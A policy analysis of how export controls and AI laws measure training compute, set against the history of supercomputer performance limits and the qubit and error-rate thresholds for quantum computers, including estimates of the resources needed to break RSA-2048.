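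Other parts of the framework did restrict training abroad, through controls on chips. According to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), data-centre operators approved to import large numbers of chips had to accept conditions on their use. Without further permission, they could not train a model above the 4E091 threshold outside the United States and the 18 partners, or rent computing power to a company from outside those countries to train one. BIS also warned cloud providers that helping such a customer was a "red flag", since the finished weights would probably go abroad.

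The chip allowances show how much BIS relied on these conditions. In early 2025 an approved operator from outside the partner countries could have held up to 633 million TPP in one country. By the conversion used for rented capacity, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, that is enough for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. BIS described the allowances as about a year behind the largest clusters. It was still prepared to let these operators own enough hardware for a controlled run, relying on reports, audits and the threat of losing their approval to stop them from carrying one out.

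#### Twenty-two months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the framework. According to the law firm Pillsbury, in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether that press release was itself a "rule".

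The replacement took a long time. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the rule on remote access removed it in November.

As a result, nobody had to count a model's training operations to find out whether it needed an export licence. The only export control based on training compute was written in detail but never applied in practice, whereas the quantum rule has had two years of applications and classifications and the chip rules have had four.

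### What counts towards the total

The text is still worth reading for its counting rules, which are more precise than those of most other laws. BIS counted the operations used in pre-training and in all later training, such as fine-tuning on a particular task, but not those used to collect and sort the data.

The computation used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the best of its own answers, is harder to count than that of ordinary training. A model uses about 2 FLOP per weight to generate a token and another 6 to learn from it. If the developer discards three out of four answers, the model generates four tokens for each one it learns from, which takes 4 × 2 + 6, or 14 FLOP per weight. A formula that counts only 6 FLOP per weight for each of those training tokens would miss more than half of that. The BIS notes cover all steps of the training process but do not mention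 reinforcement learning by name, while California's law does.

Developers could use synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, to avoid a limit on training computation. They could use most of the computation to train a "teacher" model, then transfer its abilities to a "student" model whose own total is small. Under the BIS notes, if more than 10% of the student's training used unpublished text from one teacher, the student's total included the operations used to write that text. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the total included the teacher's entire training as well.

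Suppose a company trains a closed teacher with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a student with 3 × 10²⁵. If a fifth of the student's training uses the teacher's unpublished text, the student's total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and its weights need a licence. If the share is 9%, the total is 3 × 10²⁵ and the weights need no licence. This cutoff is as abrupt as the one at 100 qubits in the quantum table, and it is easier to stay under because a developer can choose its mixture of data to the nearest per cent. A company with several closed teachers would have counted only the one trained with the most operations, and BIS ruled out counting any operation twice.

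The BIS notes do not mention failed runs, but they counted the operations used to train a particular model, so they seem to have left out abandoned attempts unless the final model started from the weights of one. The EU counts activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which probably also leaves out most abandoned attempts. A correct legal total for one model can therefore cover only a small part of the computation that made the model possible. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models.

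#### Models built on other models

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model is responsible for the result, as the provider of a new model, if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

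The Commission's limit of one third of the original compute is high. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, mainly by reinforcement learning. It reported using 147,000 chip-hours for this work, including a trial version, compared with about 2.7 million for V3's main training phase. If another company had done the same to V3's published weights, it would have used roughly 5% of the original compute, far below the limit.

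BIS had a similar rule for closed models derived from published ones. The derived models stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.) A company could have taken a published model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, added 2 × 10²⁵ of its own and exported the result freely, even though the total is above 10²⁶.

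### Who does the counting

Under all of these laws, the developer counts the computation used in a training run. Exporters could classify their own models under 4E091 or ask BIS for a decision, as makers of quantum computers do.

Calculating a training run's total computation is much easier than measuring C-NOT error. The developer's records show how many tokens the model processed and how many chips ran for how long, and the total doesn't change from one day to the next. The EU guidelines accept any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. That margin is wide compared with the quantum rule, where a few per cent can decide whether a machine needs a licence, but it means that a run reported as 8 × 10²⁴ operations could really be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

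The count is difficult to check from outside. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it sold, but normally not the chips' utilisation or which of the customer's jobs belonged to which model. Independent researchers can apply the first formula only if they know the number of weights and tokens, which the leading American companies stopped publishing years ago. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. California has no routine audit and relies largely on whistleblowers, whom its law protects from retaliation.

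A false count would therefore have to get past people inside the company more than people outside it. This gives some protection against misreporting a $140 million run, which leaves invoices, power bills and hundreds of witnesses. The protection is weaker for the rules on synthetic data, because invoices don't show what share of the training text came from one teacher model.

### Proposals for a cap

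Some researchers want to cap the total computation that any developer may use in a training run. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal but be monitored. Later training of an existing model would be capped separately at 10²³ FLOP.

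These caps are far below the compute developers now use. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the main cap, and the largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times the cap. Under the main cap, a developer could still train a model with 30 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens. The separate cap on later training matters because the treaty would leave existing models in use, and developers could otherwise keep improving them. Assuming 20% to 40% utilisation, DeepSeek's work on R1 used between 1 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the treaty would have stopped projects of roughly that size.

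To check compliance, Scher and colleagues would have governments register and monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. This threshold fits the caps fairly well, since 16 H100s at 16 bits and 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they would need only 18 days to reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods, which would allow increasingly capable models under a fixed cap. That ban would be far more intrusive than anything in export control, where even the deemed-export rules only restrict who may receive knowledge.

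In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, with a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. The second limit is needed because a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it think faster or longer, which a cap on training doesn't restrict. Both proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, but their training caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin below present models, while Aguirre would leave room for systems beyond those of early 2025. Each cap depends on how much risk and lost benefit its proponents are willing to accept, which measurement won't settle.

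### Is compute a fair proxy for danger?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best case for using total training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute generally gives a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer knows the approximate total before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The total is also easy to calculate, and a threshold based on it exempts small companies automatically because large runs are expensive. Because Heim and Koessler don't think compute measures risk well, they want regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and to decide on safeguards by other means, such as tests of what the model can do.

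In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. She also argues that governments adopted theirs without evidence. Small models keep outperforming much larger ones. For example, Hooker cites Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which beat Falcon, an older model with 180 billion.

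That example is weaker than it looks, because the small model trained on over four times as much text. By the first formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the small Llama about 7 × 10²³. Falcon used about five times as much computation, though it has more than twenty times as many weights. A threshold in FLOP already corrects for part of the effect that Hooker describes. But the small Llama overcame the remaining fivefold disadvantage in less than a year, which is still awkward for a fixed threshold.

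Results that OpenAI published in February 2025 give evidence both for and against using training compute as a measure of a model's capability. GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, solved 37% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, compared with 9% for the older and smaller GPT-4o. Both were conventional models, and the extra compute clearly helped. But o3-mini, a small and cheap model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, solved 87%. BIS had written that compute is associated with performance "given a fixed model architecture". The training method also has to be the same, which it was not for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini.

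R1 is a better-documented example of the same problem, since DeepSeek published both the scores and the chip-hours. V3 solved 39% of the problems in that competition and R1 solved 80%, after additional training that used about 5% as many chip-hours as the original run. Such a small addition would push a model over a threshold in total compute only if the model was already just below it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. By that estimate, a regulator who ranked the two by FLOP would have examined the weaker model first.

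By 2026 a new model could fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and still be more capable than an older model above it. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January, is far better at programming and mathematics than GPT-4, from 2023. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token and trained on about 30 trillion tokens in all, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would stay below the threshold even if reinforcement learning added half as much again.

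A model's danger also depends on its training data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners published in February 2025, was trained on DNA with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so they evidently saw a risk even at that scale. Biden's order would have covered the model under a separate threshold for biological data, but Trump had revoked the order a month earlier.

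Hooker's argument against fixed thresholds is therefore right, and evidence since 2024 has strengthened it. But most of that evidence concerns models that a threshold misses, and Heim and Koessler's proposal to use thresholds as a filter can still work if some models are missed, as long as regulators have another way to find them. In the EU, the Commission can designate models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's regulators have no such power, so the state's law would not cover a model that reached dangerous abilities with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

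A cap needs a much better proxy than a filter does. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, whereas a cap prohibits anyone from building the model. And if a dangerous model stays below the cap, its developer can point out that the run was legal. Scher and colleagues address this by setting the cap very low and banning research that would undermine it, which makes the cap safer but far harder for any government to accept.

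## What happened to the performance limits on supercomputers

The limits on qubits, AI chips and training runs are all less than five years old. The United States has limited exports of fast ordinary computers for much longer, and has had to keep raising the limit as computers improved. In early 1993, a computer officially counted as a supercomputer at 195 million operations per second. By January 2002, American companies could sell China a machine almost a thousand times as fast without a licence.

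During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, whose lists included computers. Supercomputers were easy to control then because only a few companies built them, each machine cost millions of dollars, and buyers needed the maker's engineers to keep it running. But an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete because ordinary computers were improving too.

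### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006 the official measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the full method, which has three steps:

1. Find the peak rate *R* of each processor, in millions of operations per second.
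2. Multiply *R* by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96). A 64-bit operation then counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half.
3. Add up the processors, starting with the fastest, and discount every one after the first.

The discounts allow for the time processors lose exchanging results. If the processors share a memory, each one after the first counts for 75% of its speed. If they have separate memories and fast links, the 2nd to the 32nd count for 75%, the 33rd to the 64th for 60%, the 65th to the 256th for 45%, and any others for 30%. A machine with 256 such processors of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore scores about 130,000 MTOPS, roughly half the simple sum.

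From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The political argument was about the limit for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, by date of announcement. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Early 1993 | 195 |
| By 1995 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
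| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip alone scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, making it faster than a whole computer for which a Chinese military buyer had needed a licence in 1996, which was rated at 2,000 MTOPS.

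Most sales needed no licence even before the large increases in the limits. *Computer Export Controls*, a 1999 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 4,092 high-performance computers that the government had cleared for sensitive countries in less than two years, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 of the 4,092 had required a licence.

### A floor and a ceiling

*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), proposes judging an export limit against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance that a government can no longer keep from foreign buyers, because they can get it from another country or from products too common to track. The ceiling is the performance that important military uses need. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without keeping that performance from foreign buyers, and a limit above the ceiling allows exports of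 machines powerful enough for those military uses. If the floor rises above the ceiling, no limit can avoid both problems.

The test depends on three premises, which Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer restated in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). First, some problems important to national security require high-performance computers to solve well. Second, some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems. Third, the machines have features that make them controllable.

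In 1995 there was still a little room between the lowest limit that was practical to enforce and the performance that some key security uses needed. The Stanford study *Building on the Basics*, as GAO summarised it in 1998, found that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly futile, and that key security uses clustered at about 7,000 and at 10,000 or more. The government set its limit for civilian buyers at 7,000, the lowest level the study considered practical to control. According to Georgia Tech, the study provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

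In 1995 the test gave an answer that was usable for only a very short time. If the floor had then risen as fast as the limit did on average between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months, it would have gone from 7,000 to 10,000 in about eight months.

The ceiling is harder to find than the floor. The 1998 study listed the machines on which American researchers had run each military application, but researchers tend to use the fastest machine they have, so a problem they solved at 20,000 MTOPS might also be solvable at 5,000, only more slowly. The study warned against reading its figures as minimum requirements. It also could not determine which countries could make good use of the machines, because US agencies had answered few of its requests for information.

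### Clusters of ordinary computers

Clustering raised the floor fastest. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers, joined by network cables, that divide a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit for China was then 28,000 MTOPS per machine, so a buyer could keep every purchase below the limit and still build a cluster with two and a half times that computing power.

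Clusters had disadvantages. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand without the maker's software. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. On one reading of that estimate, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster performed like a purpose-built machine of about 23,000 MTOPS, which would put the floor slightly below the 28,000 limit instead of far above it.

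But joining the computers together added only 10% to 30% to their price, and Livermore noted that countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour, such as China and India, could manage the extra work. One Indian facility on the US list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes was already advertising a cluster design.

A cluster may be of little use if each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, or if a commander needs the answer within seconds. For those tasks the floor was the performance of a single uncontrolled machine, which was much lower. So a limit that had become pointless for one military use could still work for another. Nobody in the government seems to have sorted military uses by whether a cluster could handle them. The President's August 2000 report to Congress mentioned that a few applications still needed traditional machines but didn't name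 them.

GAO concluded that the whole system was ineffective and recommended a panel of experts to look for alternatives. The Energy Department agreed. The Commerce and Defense Departments accepted most of the findings but rejected the panel, saying they were already studying the problem. When GAO asked for documents showing this, neither department supplied any.

### Raising the limit without looking at the ceiling

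A 1998 law nearly made the floor-and-ceiling test compulsory. It required the President, before raising the limit, to report to Congress on whether other countries could supply the faster computers, on all the potential military uses of those computers, and on how those uses would affect US security.

The President's reports dealt mainly with how powerful widely available computers would soon be. In August 2000 the government raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) because it expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. GAO found 172 known military applications that had been run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report covered only 22 of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged that the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was also inadequately justified.

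The increase to 190,000 in January 2002 had the weakest justification. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the government expected ten companies to be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server, and that no such servers had shipped in the first quarter of the year. The forecast came from industry, and a coalition of computer companies had requested the higher limit. The coalition's co-chairman was Unisys's director of government affairs.

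Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs, and according to a 2001 Energy Department report, machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

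The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps but defended the decision. It argued that clusters could replace the controlled machines for the vast majority of applications, and that America's own nuclear laboratories were moving to them. It took the 98% figure as a sign that the control had failed, while GAO took it as a sign of danger. The figure concerns only the ceiling, so it can't settle that disagreement by itself. If State was right about clusters, the floor was above the ceiling for most uses, and raising the limit sacrificed little control.

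The Commerce Department made the same argument, quoting GAO's own 2000 finding that clusters had made the system ineffective. GAO replied that buyers who relied on clusters still lost speed and had to put in more effort, and that the higher limit would spare them both. That is a fair answer, but it means "ineffective" was too strong a word. A control that can't keep computing power out of a country may still make it slower and more expensive to obtain. Defense Department officials disagreed among themselves about how large this effect was, and an October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the machines American companies sold.

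The commercial stakes were small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15.

### Why CTP gave way to a new measure

MTOPS, the unit used to set the limit, was also a problem. By 2000 officials and companies agreed that it no longer measured performance properly, because it ignored factors such as the time a processor spends waiting for memory. Experts who met in 1997 had already found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

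The second step of the formula caused some of the trouble. Ordinary chips had gained special circuits for video and sound, which worked on several short numbers at once. Under CTP, a chip that does four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scores 4 × ½ = 2 for the short operations, twice the score for the 64-bit one, although it is no better at simulating a weapon. (TPP, the measure for AI chips, avoids this error.) Calculating CTP for some computers also required trade secrets about their design, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

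Replacing MTOPS took years. Commerce's technical advisers considered counting processors but could not agree on what a processor was. They also considered a standard speed test, but its result would have varied with the customer's operating system. Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 law, and the US government gave this as one reason for refusing a European proposal to drop the measure from the Wassenaar list. In 2002 the State Department dismissed another candidate, "adjusted Gflops", as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to other Wassenaar members. Three years later the United States and Japan proposed a measure much like adjusted Gflops, and the members accepted it unanimously.

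The new measure is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ × *R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. Vector machines were expensive special orders that came closer to their peak speed on scientific problems than other machines did, and officials wanted to control them most.

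APP dealt with the problem of clusters by counting only the fastest single computer in any cluster on a standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives an example using a processor that performs 5.2 billion operations per second, for an APP of 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 of these processors on Cray's own network scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the 2006 limit of 0.75. The same 4,096 processors connected by Ethernet, four to a computer, score 0.00624 WT. The ratings differ by a factor of about a thousand, far more than the two machines differ in what they can do.

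This was defensible because anyone could buy the parts of the second machine. BIS set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. But from then on the rule controlled certain kinds of machine instead of computing power as such. BIS took the opposite approach in its November 2026 limit on aggregate TPP.

The guide also explains how to treat unusable capacity, which the quantum rule doesn't. If only the manufacturer can switch on a computer's extra speed, the exporter rates the machine as shipped and recalculates after any upgrade. Processors that the customer can't use, such as spares, don't count. A similar note for quantum computers would make clear whether qubits that the seller has switched off count towards the limits in the table.

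By 2006 the limit hardly affected trade. BIS expected the new measure to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by six, or about 90%, over the following six months. While rewriting the regulations, BIS also found an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS. The exemption had made no difference since 1998, when the basic control level rose from 260 MTOPS to 2,000, but officials had overlooked it at every revision.

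### How often the limit had to double

Wassenaar members raised the APP limit several times, and by 2022 it was 29 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised it to 70 WT, effective 14 March 2023, in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Ordinary servers with 32 processor sockets, like those banks and hospitals use for databases, had come close to the old limit. BIS expected the new limit to leave room for "a few years' growth" and predicted no change in the number of licence applications.

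The average doubling time is the number of years divided by log₂(new limit ÷ old limit).

| Period | Change in limit | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1993 – January 2002 | 195 to 190,000 MTOPS | 974-fold | 10 months |
| January 1996 – January 2002 | 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS | 27-fold | 15 months |
| April 2006 – March 2023 | 0.75 to 70 WT | 93-fold | 31 months |

In 2006, BIS replaced the limit of 190,000 MTOPS with one of 0.75 WT. The two measures don't convert exactly, but treating these limits as equal gives an average doubling time of about 22 months from 1993 to 2023. The true doubling time is slightly shorter, because BIS said the 2006 change loosened the control somewhat.

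Much of the growth in the world's computing power since 2006 has been in standard clusters and arithmetic on short numbers, which APP leaves out, so the limit's slower pace doesn't mean that computing power grew more slowly. Nvidia's H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so at a weight of 0.3 it scores about 20 WT, 27 times the 2006 limit for a whole computer. The newer GB300 processor is far better at AI but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, because Nvidia gave most of the chip to arithmetic on shorter numbers. Its APP is about 0.4 WT, low enough that it would have been legal to export in 2006. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. Updating the figure every few years could not have turned APP into a limit on AI, so BIS had to write a separate one.

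### The same test for quantum computers

For quantum computers, the floor for a useful control (what buyers can already get elsewhere) is still well below the ceiling (what a feared military use requires). Code-breaking, the military use that governments fear most, needs a far larger machine than any on sale. China's Tianyan-504 puts the floor for Chinese buyers at around 500 qubits, if its gates are accurate enough to match a controlled machine. BIS therefore has a wide range of workable thresholds, and its table, which runs from 34 to 2,000 qubits, is at the bottom of that range or partly below it.

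This is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the Stanford studies, since no important military problem is known to need a 100-qubit machine. The danger from present quantum computers lies mostly in what a buyer can learn about building the next one, not in what the buyer can calculate, as the test assumes. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on how much a buyer can learn from an imported machine, and BIS has published no evidence on that.

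Buyers can't yet cluster small quantum computers into a more powerful machine, as they can with AI chips. An Ethernet network carries only zeros and ones, so it can't make twenty 100-qubit computers work as one 2,000-qubit machine. That would require links that carry quantum states, which are still slow and prone to error.

The gap between widely available quantum computers and those capable of code-breaking could still close faster than the equivalent gap did for supercomputers. The computing power needed for a given weapons simulation changed fairly little, while the power of widely available computers rose past it. In quantum computing, the requirement itself is falling, because every improvement in factoring methods or error correction reduces the number of qubits needed for code-breaking.

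## How the quantum and AI limits go out of date

A fixed threshold can go out of date in three ways. It can start to cover ordinary products, as the supercomputer limit did whenever business servers reached it. It can start to miss dangerous products, because better methods get the same result from a smaller machine or training run. Or the quantity it measures can stop tracking the danger, in which case raising or lowering the threshold doesn't help.

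Officials usually raise a limit that covers too much and lower one that misses too much. Changing the number cannot fix a limit that does both, because correcting one problem makes the other worse. The thresholds on AI training compute already have both problems. The quantum table does not, although some of the figures behind it are changing almost as fast as those behind the compute thresholds.

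### Which quantum computers are over the line

The table below applies the 4A906 limits to well-known machines. The error rates are the makers' own averages for two-qubit gates, which are not always C-NOTs, so a result close to a limit is uncertain. The Chinese machines indicate what buyers in China can get domestically.

| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit at that size | Over the line? |
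|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Condor (2023) | 1,121 | No clear average | 6 × 10⁻³ | Unclear |
| Quantinuum H2 (2024) | 56 | 1–2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Atom Computing's neutral-atom machine (2024) | 256 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | No |
| Google Willow (2024) | 105 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ on the better of two chips | 10⁻³ | No |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0, China (2024) | 105 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | No |
| Tianyan-504, China (2024) | 504 | No clear average | 4 × 10⁻³ | Unclear |
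| IBM Heron, third version (2025) | 156 | Above 10⁻³ for most pairs | 10⁻³ | Probably not |
| IonQ Forte Enterprise (on sale in 2026) | 36 | – | 10⁻⁴ | No, according to IonQ |
| IonQ Tempo (on sale in 2026) | 100 | – | 10⁻³ | No, according to IonQ |
| Quantinuum Helios (2025, still leading in 2026) | 98 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | No |

BIS wrote in 2024 that a near-term generation of quantum computers would exceed the control threshold. Two years later, Condor has enough qubits and some small prototypes are accurate enough, but none of these machines clearly meets both requirements.

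Helios comes closest to needing a licence. Quantinuum lists 98 qubits and a typical two-qubit error of 8 × 10⁻⁴. Sandia National Laboratories' *In the Mountain West, a quantum computing collaboration announces major results* gives a measured accuracy of 99.921%, which is an error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. Both errors are about eight times the limit for the table's lowest qubit range. With two more qubits, Helios would move into the next range, where the limit is 10⁻³, and its typical error would be low enough to require a licence. However, Quantinuum also lists a maximum error of 2 × 10⁻³, which is over that limit, so the requirement would depend on which figure was used.

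Nothing suggests that Quantinuum stopped at 98 qubits because of the rule. Quantinuum's David Hayes seems to have been aiming for a round number. Constellation Research's *Quantinuum launches Helios quantum computer, touts fidelity, enterprise customers* quotes him as saying, "We got close. It's 98".

The two missing qubits would hardly change what Helios can do. Rodenburg (2024), in *Estimating the Power of a Quantum Computer*, gives a rough formula for how many qubits a machine can put to use without error correction:

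Usable qubits = the smaller of *n* and ε^(−1/(*k*+1))

Here *n* is the number of qubits, ε is the error of an arbitrary operation on any two of them, and *k* describes how fast the length of the calculation grows with its width. For Shor's factoring algorithm, *k* is 3. An arbitrary operation can take three C-NOTs and seven single-qubit gates, so ε is about 2.6 × 10⁻³ for Helios. The formula then gives about four usable qubits for factoring. It would also give four for a machine with 10,000 such qubits, and without error correction only better gates would raise that number.

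IonQ classifies both Forte Enterprise and Tempo as EAR99, the category for goods subject to the export regulations but not on the control list. It sells Tempo as a 100-qubit machine. If the classification is right, either Tempo's average error is above one in a thousand or fewer than 100 of its qubits count as working.

IBM's machines show why BIS was right to use both qubit count and error rate. The largest superconducting processor named in *Quantum Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, is still IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor, built in 2023. IBM then turned to smaller, better chips. In late 2025 it reported that 57 of the 176 linked qubit pairs on its newest 156-qubit Heron had error rates below one in a thousand. A limit of, say, 1,000 qubits with no condition on errors would have covered Condor but not the smaller, better chips that followed.

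The same survey mentions neutral-atom arrays of more than 6,000 atoms, three times the size at which the table no longer sets a limit on errors. But nobody has yet shown that many atoms working as fully controlled, connected qubits, which takes more than holding them in place.

The next quantum computers should cross the threshold for needing a licence. Quantinuum's published plans include a 192-qubit successor to Helios in 2027. IonQ reported an error of 10⁻⁴ on prototypes in October 2025 and planned to build 256-qubit machines with the same technology. A machine of that size needs a licence even at an error twenty times higher. These machines would still be among the best in the world, so BIS intended to control them. The table will start to cover ordinary products only when university departments can routinely buy such machines.

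### The falling price of code-breaking

The usual benchmark for code-breaking is RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that can be broken by factoring a 2,048-bit number. No quantum computer can do this yet, so researchers estimate what kind of machine could.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumption about the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Error of 10⁻³, links between neighbours |
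| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Error of 10⁻³, many long-range links |
| Cat-qubit design, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Qubits that never flip between 0 and 1 |

Between 2019 and 2025 the estimate fell twentyfold, even though the assumed hardware did not improve. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) explains where the savings came from. Craig Gidney's 2025 design replaces arithmetic on one huge number with arithmetic on its remainders after division by many small primes, which needs fewer logical qubits at a time. It also packs idle logical qubits more densely and uses fewer resources to prepare the special states that some error-corrected gates consume.

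The later estimates assume more capable hardware. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, use codes that protect many logical qubits in one shared block, whereas the surface code gives each its own patch. With 400,000 physical qubits, their design would take a day instead of a month, and at an error rate of 10⁻⁴ the minimum falls to 53,000 qubits. But each qubit needs links to as many as ten others, some of them far away on the chip. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that these codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders (programs that identify which errors have occurred). It adds that such a machine might be harder to build well than a larger one with simpler wiring.

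That objection is fair, and it also applies to the cat-qubit design. A cat qubit stores information in a superconducting circuit in a way that strongly suppresses one of the two main types of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes that this type never occurs, and its estimate of 23,000 qubits rises to about 45,000 under less favourable conditions. Unlike the drop from 20 million qubits to one million, which came entirely from better mathematics, the further drop to 23,000 therefore comes partly from a change of machine.

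Between the first two rows, the estimated number of physical qubits needed halved about every 17 months, or about every 11 months if the February 2026 estimate is included. This can't go on for long, because each logical qubit needs at least one physical qubit. *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026) analyses a version of the RSA-2048 calculation that uses 1,399 logical qubits. If the estimate kept halving every 11 months, it would fall from 100,000 to 1,399 in less than six years, and a real machine would need many more than 1,399 physical qubits.

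The falling estimates weaken the quantum table less than one might expect, because it covers every gate-based machine with 2,000 or more qubits. Even with only two physical qubits for each logical one, a machine that could break RSA-2048 with 1,399 logical qubits would need about 2,800 physical qubits, so the table would still cover it. BIS set its threshold so far below the size of such a machine that researchers have cut the gap by a factor of 200 or more without closing it.

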